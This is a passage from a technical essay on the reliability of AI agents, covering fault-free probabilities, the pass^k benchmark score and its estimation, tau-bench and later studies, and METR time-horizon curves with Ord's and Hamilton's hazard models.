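A more important restriction for AI agents is that exchangeability excludes any trend. The agent in the last section whose kth task fails independently with probability 0.01/k² has a bounded failure probability, although it is never fault-free. The theorem doesn't apply to it because its first task is riskier than its hundredth. An agent that learns, or whose notes slowly fill up with mistakes, doesn't have exchangeable tasks either. In these cases, one has to check whether the hazards have a finite sum.

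### A share of a population or a degree of belief

Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of a program as a random draw from all the programs that a given problem and development process might produce. P is then the share of those programs that are perfect. Similarly, Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers of aircraft software how many of 100 systems that have met a particular group of objectives in the standard DO-178C would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements.

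P can also be an assessor's degree of belief about one program that already exists. That program either has a fault or it doesn't, and P changes with the evidence although the program stays the same. Rushby and colleagues use this reading to explain why DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for the least critical level they list. They say the extra work makes assessors more confident that the software has no faults. A single failure reduces P to zero, while a period without failures raises it by an amount that depends on what the assessor assumed beforehand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) looks for the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs.

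The two readings share a formula but imply different risks. If a company runs 1,000 separately built agents and 90% of such agents are fault-free, about 100 will eventually fail. If it runs 1,000 copies of one agent and is 90% sure it is fault-free, there is a 90% chance that no copy ever fails and a 10% chance that they all do, given enough tasks. The expected number of failing agents is 100 in both cases. Copies of a deployed agent normally share the same model, instructions and tools, so a company with many customers is closer to the second case, and a fault may affect all of them.

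### What a language-model agent could be free of

Some failures consist of text, such as a wrong answer or an insult. If the model gives every token a nonzero probability, as in the Markov-chain argument of the last section, P is zero for these failures, although q may be so small that no one ever sees one.

Developers can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token. The same input then always leads to the same output, so each input either always causes a failure or never does. The agent is fault-free only if no input it might receive causes a failure. Nobody can check every possible input to an agent that reads emails and web pages.

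The prospects of having no fault are much better for actions. An agent with no means of making payments can't make an unauthorised one, whatever its token probabilities are, just as the agent in the last section couldn't delete a database without permission. Bertolino and Strigini find a P above 90% plausible in two situations. In the first, which is close to this case, the claim concerns only a specific kind of failure, and a proof or rigorous check rules it out. In the second, a program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines of meticulously checked code.

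The software that controls a language model's permissions might fit the second description, though the model itself does not. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar arrangement at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of this code was correct, so the requirement was a failure probability no worse than one in 1,000 demands. The backup system was hard-wired and far simpler, and Littlewood and Rushby think engineers might have been able to claim that it had no design faults.

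Taking a tool away shifts the uncertainty from the model's behavior to the agent's configuration. People may set a permission wrongly, or give the agent a general-purpose command line that can reach the payment service by a route they overlooked. Such a route either exists from the start or it doesn't, and P describes this sort of uncertainty well. Suppose 2% of installations leave a route open, and the model would use it on one task in 10,000. F(n) is then 1.3% after 10,000 tasks and never exceeds 2%. If every installation gave the agent the payment tool, F(n) would be 63% after 10,000 tasks and would keep rising toward 100%.

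P should never be set at one, however good the checks are. UK assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10^(−4) or 10^(−5), according to Littlewood and Rushby. They interpret these limits as an admission that some doubt always remains, for example about whether the safety requirements themselves are right.

### When the conditions change

An agent's environment changes over time. *Grounded Scaling* lists A/B tests, personalised results, rate limits and anti-bot measures among the reasons a website may respond differently to the same action. Users also make new kinds of requests. An agent that is fault-free in March may therefore not be fault-free in June, which raises doubts about any claim about an endless run.

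Software reliability researchers reply that a claim of fault-freeness always applies to stated conditions. Strigini and Povyakalo define it for a range of demands and the responses they require. The claim still holds if the mix of tasks within that range changes. Suppose an agent mishandles one refund in ten and makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is 0.1% if refunds make up 1% of its tasks, and 5% if they make up half. An agent that cannot fail on any of these tasks has a failure rate of zero under both mixes. In this respect, a claim of fault-freeness carries over to new uses better than a measured failure rate does, though it guarantees nothing outside the stated range.

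This answer preserves the definition but gives an endless run little protection. Suppose the agent's tools or surroundings change every month, and each change has an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault that eventually causes a failure. The probability that the agent is still fault-free after m months is at most 0.99^m, which drops below one half after 69 months. The failure probability is compounding again, now over changes instead of tasks. To keep it bounded, the chance of a new fault would have to shrink fast enough that the sum of these chances over all changes is finite, or the changes would have to leave the relevant safeguard intact. For example, an agent with no means of payment still can't make a payment after a website changes its layout.

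Conditions can also differ from one session to the next. *Grounded Scaling* contains a lemma about chains of steps that share a hidden session state s, such as whether a supplier's website is showing stale prices that day. Given s, the steps succeed independently, step i with probability δ_i(s). The probability that k steps all succeed is the average of δ_1(s)δ_2(s)…δ_k(s) over sessions. Suppose a purchasing agent has six steps that each succeed 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all six is 53%. If instead all the steps succeed in 90% of sessions and all fail in the other 10%, the chance is 90%, regardless of the number of steps.

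The lemma's limit for long chains, mentioned in the first section, is the share of sessions in which no step can fail. This is the floor P, applied to sessions instead of programs. The paper adds that without such sessions the success probability falls to zero exponentially. Neither statement holds in general. If each session has its own constant success rate, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the success probability after k steps is 1/(k + 1), which falls much more slowly. And if step i fails with probability 0.01/i² in every session, then no session is free of risk, yet about 98.4% of chains never fail. The limit is correct if each session's success rate stays the same from step to step.

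To get more sessions without failures, the paper proposes giving agents environments that respond consistently and promptly, rank results by relevance and let agents check those results independently. Consistency alone would not help, because δ measures whether a response is correct. For example, a website that always returns the same wrong price is perfectly consistent but has a δ of zero.

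## What repeated-trial scores such as pass^k measure

Many agent benchmarks now report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. An agent that succeeds in eight out of eight attempts at a task may be unable to fail it. As k grows, pass^k can only fall, and it falls by less with each further attempt, so its graph tends to flatten out. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the failure probability is bounded for an agent that meets a stream of different tasks, even though the flat part of the graph looks like the survival curve of a system with some chance of having no fault.

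### Definitions and estimates

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k as a counterpart to an older score, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is useful when programmers can generate many programs and use automatic tests to find one that works. But a customer-service agent usually has one chance to handle a refund, and the next customer with the same request should get the same treatment.

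To estimate both scores, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, Yao and colleagues use

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. The second is the share that contain only failures. Here are the results for four made-up tasks with four trials each:

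| Task | Successes in 4 trials | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 2.25 (56%) | 71% | 42% | 25% |

Task B's four trials form six pairs, and three of those pairs leave out the failure, so its pass^2 is 50%. With k = 1, both scores equal the ordinary success rate, 56%.

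A simpler method is to raise each task's observed success rate to the power k, but this overestimates pass^k on average. If the agent succeeds half the time, the true pass^2 is 25%, but the simpler method gives 31% on average when each task is tried four times. For task B, it would put pass^4 at 32%, even though one of the four trials failed.

### How τ-bench scores a trial

τ-bench (short for tool-agent-user benchmark) has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database.

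In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A trial succeeds if the final database is identical to the one that the benchmark's designers worked out beforehand and the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Nobody grades the rest of the conversation, so the agent can take any route to the right result.

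Every trial of a task uses the same instructions, policy and starting database, so only the models' wording and choices vary. In the main experiments, Yao and colleagues turned off random sampling for the agent but left it on for the simulated customer, so the customer probably caused much of the variation.

The scoring can pass an agent that breaks the policy or fail one that follows it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may pass even if it processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. Princeton's *Benchmark* page uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because of problems with the rest, including answer keys that cancel flights that the policy forbids canceling. An agent that follows the policy will fail such a task every time, and running more trials only makes the failure look more consistent.

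### Results from 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best results in the original τ-bench paper. It succeeded in 61.2% of retail trials, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, later reported that the best models succeeded on more than 80% of single attempts in retail but still struggled to succeed every time.

A larger set of results came out in 2026. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checks each trial's final records, including whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have. They report these scores, among others:

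| Model | pass^1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points on a single attempt and by 30 points over 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so its difficulty on most tasks is succeeding consistently.

The pass^20 figures are probably somewhat too high. With 20 trials, the τ-bench estimate of pass^20 is the share of the 507 tasks that the model solved all 20 times. Kimi-K3's 17.60% doesn't match a whole number of tasks, since 89 tasks would be 17.55% and 90 would be 17.75%. Li and colleagues apparently used the simpler method of raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, under which a task with 19 successes in 20 contributes 36% instead of nothing.

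### What pass^k approaches as k grows

If the agent succeeds at task i with probability p_i on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding in all k attempts is p_i^k, and pass^k is the average of p_i^k over the tasks. As k grows, p_i^k approaches zero for every task with p_i below one, so pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails, as with the fleets of unchanging agents in the last section.

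Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. For example, one agent might succeed 60% of the time on every task, while the other always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| k | pass^k, 60% on every task | pass^k, always or never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 60% |
| 4 | 13% | 60% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 60% |

Real agents fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 5 is closer to the always-or-never agent than Kimi-K3 is. If we take Claude Opus 5's pass^20 as the share of tasks it never fails, its success rate on the remaining tasks is about 36%. By the same calculation, Kimi-K3 has a much smaller share of tasks it never fails, and its success rate on the rest is 48%.

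Pass^k is an average across tasks, so it can also hide changes in individual tasks. If an update takes ten tasks from always failing to always passing and ten others from always passing to always failing, pass^k stays the same for every k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* therefore compares repeated runs of each task before and after a change.

### Repeating one task versus working through many

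A deployed agent rarely gets the same task eight times in a row. More often, each request differs from the one before. Suppose that each new task is a random draw from the benchmark and that one task has no effect on the next. The simple formula from the first section then applies, with the average of the p_i, written μ, as the chance of success on each task:

S(n) = μ^n.

For GPT-4o in 2024, this gives 0.61^8, or about 2%, for eight successes in a row, compared with a pass^8 of about 25%.

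The two numbers differ because pass^k uses one randomly drawn task for all k attempts, instead of drawing a new task for each attempt. If the agent never fails the task drawn, it succeeds on all k attempts. With fresh draws, it may get a hard task on any attempt. The average of p_i^k is never less than μ^k, and the two are equal only if every task is equally hard for the agent (or k is 1). pass^k is therefore always at least as high as the chance of k successes in a row on fresh tasks, and it can be far higher. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 has a pass^20 of 47.5%, but its chance of succeeding on 20 randomly drawn tasks in a row is 0.665^20, or about 1 in 3,500.

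The always-or-never agent's pass^k stays at 60% however large k gets, but this doesn't bound its probability of failure over a long run. On a stream of random tasks, it fails each with probability 0.4, the same as the other agent, so both have a 98% chance of at least one failure within eight tasks, and F(n) goes to one for both. When tasks are drawn independently from a fixed mix, F(n) stays bounded below one only if μ is exactly one, which means that the agent cannot fail any task in the mix and F(n) is zero.

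If the stream is a fixed list of tasks instead of a random draw, S(n) is p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n. A single task that the agent always fails makes S(n) zero. The product is never larger than the nth power of the probabilities' average, so fixing the list in advance doesn't stop the risk of failure from compounding.

pass^k does describe some real situations. Suppose 1,000 shops each use GPT-4o for one recurring request, and their requests have the same mix of difficulty as the retail tasks. After eight rounds, about 250 shops would have seen no failure. For the owner of one of those shops, the flat part of the curve is good news, since it may mean that the agent never fails the one thing the shop needs. For the company that runs the service for all 1,000 shops, failures began almost immediately.

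An operator could also try to use the agent only for tasks it never fails. If the always-or-never agent received only the 60% of tasks it can do, its F(n) would be zero. pass^k would then estimate the share of tasks the operator could safely hand over. But the operator needs a way to recognise those tasks before the agent starts, and the score alone doesn't provide one.

### When the test tasks differ from the real ones

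μ depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the overall success rate is 35%. If the proportions are reversed, the rate is 65%, and the chance of four successes in a row on fresh tasks rises from 1.5% to 18%, although the agent is the same.

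They also separate two sources of uncertainty in a measured success rate. If the benchmark's tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the variance of the measured rate is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / number of tasks.

More trials per task reduce only the variance within a task. With 115 tasks and one trial each, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points for both of the agents with a 60% success rate. With eight trials each, it falls to 1.6 points for the agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. For the agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, it stays at 4.6 points regardless of the number of trials, because all the uncertainty comes from which tasks were sampled. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

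The tasks may also be too short. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that τ-bench tasks take only minutes, and instead measures how pass^k falls as tasks get longer.

### Why k can't exceed the number of trials

A tester who has run each task eight times can estimate pass^8 without bias, but not pass^9. The τ-bench formula divides zero by zero when n = 8 and k = 9, because eight trials contain no groups of nine. No other formula can give an unbiased estimate either. The probability of any particular result in n trials is a polynomial of degree at most n in p, the success probability on each trial. The average value of anything calculated from the results is therefore also such a polynomial, so it cannot equal p^(n+1) for every p.

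Extending the curve by eye is unreliable because different patterns of failure can produce about the same scores. Suppose an agent gets about the same scores on two benchmarks as GPT-4o did in retail. On benchmark X, it never fails 25% of the tasks and succeeds 48% of the time on the others. On benchmark Y, it succeeds 97% of the time on 32% of the tasks and 44% of the time on the others.

| k | pass^k on X | pass^k on Y |
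|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| 2 | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| 4 | 29.0% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 17.4% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 1.5% |
| Limit | 25% | 0% |

The curves stay within two percentage points of each other up to k = 8, a gap too small to detect with 115 tasks. After that, one is flat and the other goes to zero. A plateau in the measured range therefore doesn't show that the agent has any tasks it never fails, even if it only repeats one task.

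The simpler method of raising the observed rate to a power does produce a number for k = 1,000, which makes it more dangerous here. It treats every task with a perfect record as one that the agent can never fail. A task with a true success rate of 97% gets eight out of eight 78% of the time, and 20 out of 20 more than half the time. (How low a failure rate a perfect record can establish is a question for the section on testing.)

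### Varying the wording and breaking the tools

Changing the conditions between repeated trials can bring them closer to real use. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) rewords the instructions and makes some tool calls fail. At the stronger of the two levels tested, the rewording uses synonyms and reorders the requirements, and also adds irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. The success criterion stays the same. For example, if the task is to book the cheapest flight, the right reservation must exist at the end.

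Pass^k can change greatly depending on whether the wording of a request varies between trials. Suppose an agent always fails when a request has one particular wording, which one customer in ten uses, and otherwise always succeeds. If the tester picks a wording once and repeats it, pass^8 is 90%. If the tester picks a new wording at random for each trial, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The second test is closer to a stream of tasks, where each task is a new draw.

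In Gupta's experiments, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original wording and 88.1% with the stronger rewording. Adding tool faults to the rewording reduced this to 84%. When Gupta tested the faults separately, the success rate was lowest with rate limits (a service refusing requests after too many), at 93.75%, and highest with timeouts, at 98.75%. But each of these rates comes from 80 runs, so the difference is between five failures and one.

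The study covers 20 artificial tasks, two older models and only two trials per setting, which is too little to show whether any curve levels off. Its results by domain do give a hint about the type of failure. On travel tasks, one of the agents had a success rate of 87.5% and a pass^2 of 75%. These figures are only possible if no task failed in both trials, and the same is true of the support and e-commerce tasks. So the failures look like occasional slips on tasks the agent could do, which is closer to the agent with a 60% success rate on every task than to the one that always succeeds on some tasks and never on others. Gupta also suggests that an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark will score 70–80% in production. That may be right, but it's a guess, since none of the tests took place in production.

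### Scoring consistency separately from success

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that users can't judge from a success rate alone how far to rely on an agent. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 corrected airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling. They ran each task five times and added runs with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats.

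From these runs they calculated twelve metrics. Four measure consistency: whether the agent gets the same result each time, takes the same types of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. Three measure how well it handles the three kinds of disturbance, and three measure how well its stated confidence matches its results. The last two measure how often it breaks rules and how serious the breaches are. The main finding is that over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Most models handled tool faults well, but some were much more sensitive to rewording than others.

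The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For a task with observed success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which they then average over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails. One that succeeds half the time would score 0 over a very large number of runs. (With five runs it averages 0.2, because chance usually moves the observed success rate away from one half.)

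Rabanser and colleagues deliberately score consistent failure highly, because they want to measure consistency separately from ability. Their example is again an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. If it fails the same 40% of tasks every time, its outcome consistency is 1, and its developers can find the cause or avoid giving it those tasks. They can do neither if its failures are spread unpredictably across all tasks, in which case its outcome consistency is about 0.04 over many runs.

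This is a reasonable way to choose an agent to repair, but it provides very little information about F(n). An agent that fails every task has perfect outcome consistency and is certain to fail on its first task. The metric can also fall as an agent improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0. That may explain a little of the gap between reliability and accuracy, though outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score.

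On Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, the agent with the lowest accuracy of the 13 listed (32.1%) has the second-highest outcome consistency (0.69). Tasks it mostly solved can account for at most 0.32 of that consistency score, so more than half of the score comes from tasks it mostly failed.

Keeping an agent away from the tasks it fails also requires predicting which tasks those are, and the agents' own confidence helped little with this on τ-bench. For most models, accepting only the answers they were most confident about worked no better than accepting answers at random, though it worked modestly better for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. The agents gave their confidence only after finishing the task, which is too late to prevent a mistake such as cancelling the wrong flight.

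Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would lose almost nothing in an average. They calculate a separate safety score as one minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the breach, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even this separate score can be misleading for long runs. The table below lists four agents from the Princeton leaderboard. For the last column, I calculated how many tasks it would take for at least one rule violation to become more likely than not, assuming violations are independent and continue at the measured rate.

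| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Safety score | Tasks without a violation | Tasks until F(n) for violations passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 0.99 | 98% | 35 |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 69 |
| 59.2% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 92% | 9 |
| 32.1% | 0.69 | 0.81 | 69% | 2 |

The second agent's safety score rounds to a perfect 1.00, yet the agent would probably break a rule within 69 tasks. These numbers are rough because they come from only 26 tasks, a language model judged the violations, and many of the violations were minor. But the score multiplies frequency by severity for a single task, so someone planning to run the agent on thousands of tasks needs to know frequency and severity separately.

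Rabanser and colleagues don't try to estimate S(n). They note that engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability of running without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and a stable environment. They think AI agents currently lack all three, and they list as an open question how to define "survival" for agents that run for hours or days. pass^k avoids the unknown mix of tasks by holding the task fixed, so it can't be used to determine whether F(n) is bounded when tasks vary.

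## How failure rates change with the length of a task

Graphs of an agent's success rate against task length look like survival curves, and several researchers have fitted survival formulas to them. If the success rate levelled off above zero as tasks got longer, the probability of failing within a task would be bounded below one. The fitted curves all fall to zero, but any curve produced by these formulas would, and the longest tasks tested are too short to show whether real agents' success rates do too.

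### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Length means the time a skilled person needs. The agent is usually several times faster when it succeeds.

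METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent on every task several times and fits the curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the success rate on tasks that take people time t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Statisticians call this curve log-logistic, because it has the familiar S-shape of a logistic curve when the time axis is logarithmic.

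*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for the second estimate is 5 to 66 hours. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that leaving out the publicly available tasks would reduce the Opus 4.6 estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

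The estimates are so uncertain because METR has too few tasks that the best agents usually fail. The current suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer, according to METR's (2026) announcement of it. None takes more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

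Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's tasks.

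### Ord's half-life

Ord proposed a simple explanation for the decline in 2025. Suppose a long task is a series of small subtasks, all of which have to succeed. Suppose also that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, regardless of how much it has already done. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

This is the constant-hazard formula from the first section, applied to the minutes within a task instead of to a series of tasks. The 50% horizon h becomes a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

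Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also compared his curve with METR's for six agents, by eye rather than with a formal statistical test, and judged that his fitted about as well overall, with one adjustable number instead of two.

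If the model is right, agents are highly reliable only on very short tasks. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the same two curves on a collection of mathematical programming problems. It notes that METR's curve doesn't assume exponential decay but needs an extra parameter for each model.

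Humans didn't fit Ord's model. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data mixed people of different abilities, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

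### Hamilton's reanalysis

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rise or fall during a task. Its survival formula is

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

where s is a time scale and κ (kappa) is the shape. The hazard at time t is (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as for a car part that wears out, and if κ is below 1, it falls. Choosing s so that S(h) is one half gives a more convenient form:

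S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ).

Hamilton found a Weibull shape below 1 for every agent, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the Weibull formula includes his own as a special case and can never fit worse. He puts the typical shape for agents at about 0.6.

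The shape makes a large difference on long tasks. At ten times the 50% horizon, (t/h)^0.6 is 3.98, so an agent with a shape of 0.6 succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5^3.98). With a constant hazard it would succeed 0.1% of the time, and with the human shape of 0.37 about 20%. But a lower shape makes short tasks more likely to fail. At a tenth of the 50% horizon, the success rate is 93% with a constant hazard, 84% with a shape of 0.6 and 74% with the human shape.

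Progress in AI has mostly changed the time scale s. Hamilton found no clear relation between a model's size and its shape parameter, though he warns that the data for older models are thin. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape close to the human one, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was unremarkable. The fit instead gave it a human-like time scale and a shape similar to other agents'.

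Errors in the task lengths may partly explain the low shape parameter, κ. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of the true length. Such errors flatten the fitted curve, which lowers κ. METR tried to correct for this, and its Weibull figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a κ of about 0.5 before the correction and 0.66 after it. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

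### Why a falling hazard still isn't enough

For very long tasks, a falling hazard is better than a constant one, but the failure probability stays bounded away from 1 only if the total hazard is finite. In the Weibull formula, the total hazard up to time t is (t/s)^κ, which grows without limit for every positive κ, so the success rate goes to zero as tasks get longer.

Under the doubling rule from the second section, the probability of failure stays below 1 only if the hazard drops by more than half each time the task length doubles. It drops by 24% with a shape of 0.6 and by 35% with the human shape. With METR's log-logistic curve, the drop approaches half as tasks get longer, whatever β is. This is the same borderline case as the 0.01/k agent, so failure is still eventually certain.

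The table compares these curves with one that levels off. In the last column, 10% of tasks are impossible for the agent to fail, however long they are, and the rest follow a Weibull curve. The last three curves are equally steep at the 50% horizon.

| Length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic | Levels off at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
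| 0.1 | 93% | 84% | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 30% | 32% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| 100 | about 0% | 0.002% | 2% | 10% |
| No end | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The longest tasks in METR's suite take at most 30 hours, which is 2.5 times the horizon of an agent with a 12-hour horizon. In the row for 2.5, the last three curves are within two percentage points of each other, so METR's data on its strongest agents can't show whether their success rate levels off.

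Weaker agents are more informative, because the suite extends much further beyond their horizons. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, so an eight-hour task is 120 times as long. At that length, a success-rate floor of 10% ought to be visible, but a floor of 1% could easily go unnoticed. If the agent were certain to succeed at one long task in a hundred, there would be a 73% chance that the suite's 31 longest tasks included none of them.

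### The 99% horizon

The curves also differ for short tasks, and this difference matters more to someone who wants an agent to do many tasks without a failure. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve. Hamilton finds tenfold to hundredfold gaps at success rates around 99.9%.

The data don't show which curve is right. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of the 14 language models Hamilton analysed and the log-logistic for the other seven, though the log-logistic did slightly better in a statistical model that pooled all 14. METR later tested both curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it, and the two curves did about equally well. Ord leans slightly toward the Weibull because he finds it more plausible on general grounds, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very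 uncertain.

The size of the gap varies by agent. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds on the log-logistic curve and 8 seconds on the Weibull. This gap is much smaller than Ord's, and both horizons are far shorter than the model's 50% horizon of 12 hours.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent ones.

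A few failures on easy tasks have a large effect on the published time horizons. When METR changed its data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures had flattened the whole curve, which raised the predicted success rates on long tasks.

METR also tried a version of its curve in which the success rate can't exceed 99.5% on any task. It based this ceiling loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If agents do have such a ceiling, making tasks shorter eventually stops lowering the failure rate per task. If failures are also independent, F(n), the chance of at least one failure in n tasks, would pass 50% by the 139th task, however short the tasks were.

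### Is the decline faster than geometric?

Hamilton found a slower decline than Ord's model predicts, whereas *Beyond pass@1* reports a faster one. The latter study covers ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. With three attempts per task and two versions of the agent software, it comprises 23,392 runs. The mean success rates below are for the simpler version, which has no separate memory.

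"Geometric" means the constant-hazard rule that doubling a task's length squares its success rate. The paper treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long, so their predicted success rates are the short-task rate raised to the second and fourth powers. The predicted averages can be calculated from the mean short-task rate across models, or by applying the rule to each model separately and then averaging. The second method is fairer because the models differ so much, with success rates on short tasks from 25% to 95%.

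| Human time | Observed mean success | Prediction from the mean | Mean of the ten predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | – | – |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 58% | 62% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 34% | 46% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | – | – |

On medium tasks, the observed average is close to both predictions. On long tasks, it is above both, so the average declines more slowly than a geometric curve.

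The paper supports its claim with two models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, compared with the 33% the rule predicts, and Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with a predicted 28.6%. Both comparisons are correct, but eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on long tasks than the rule predicts.

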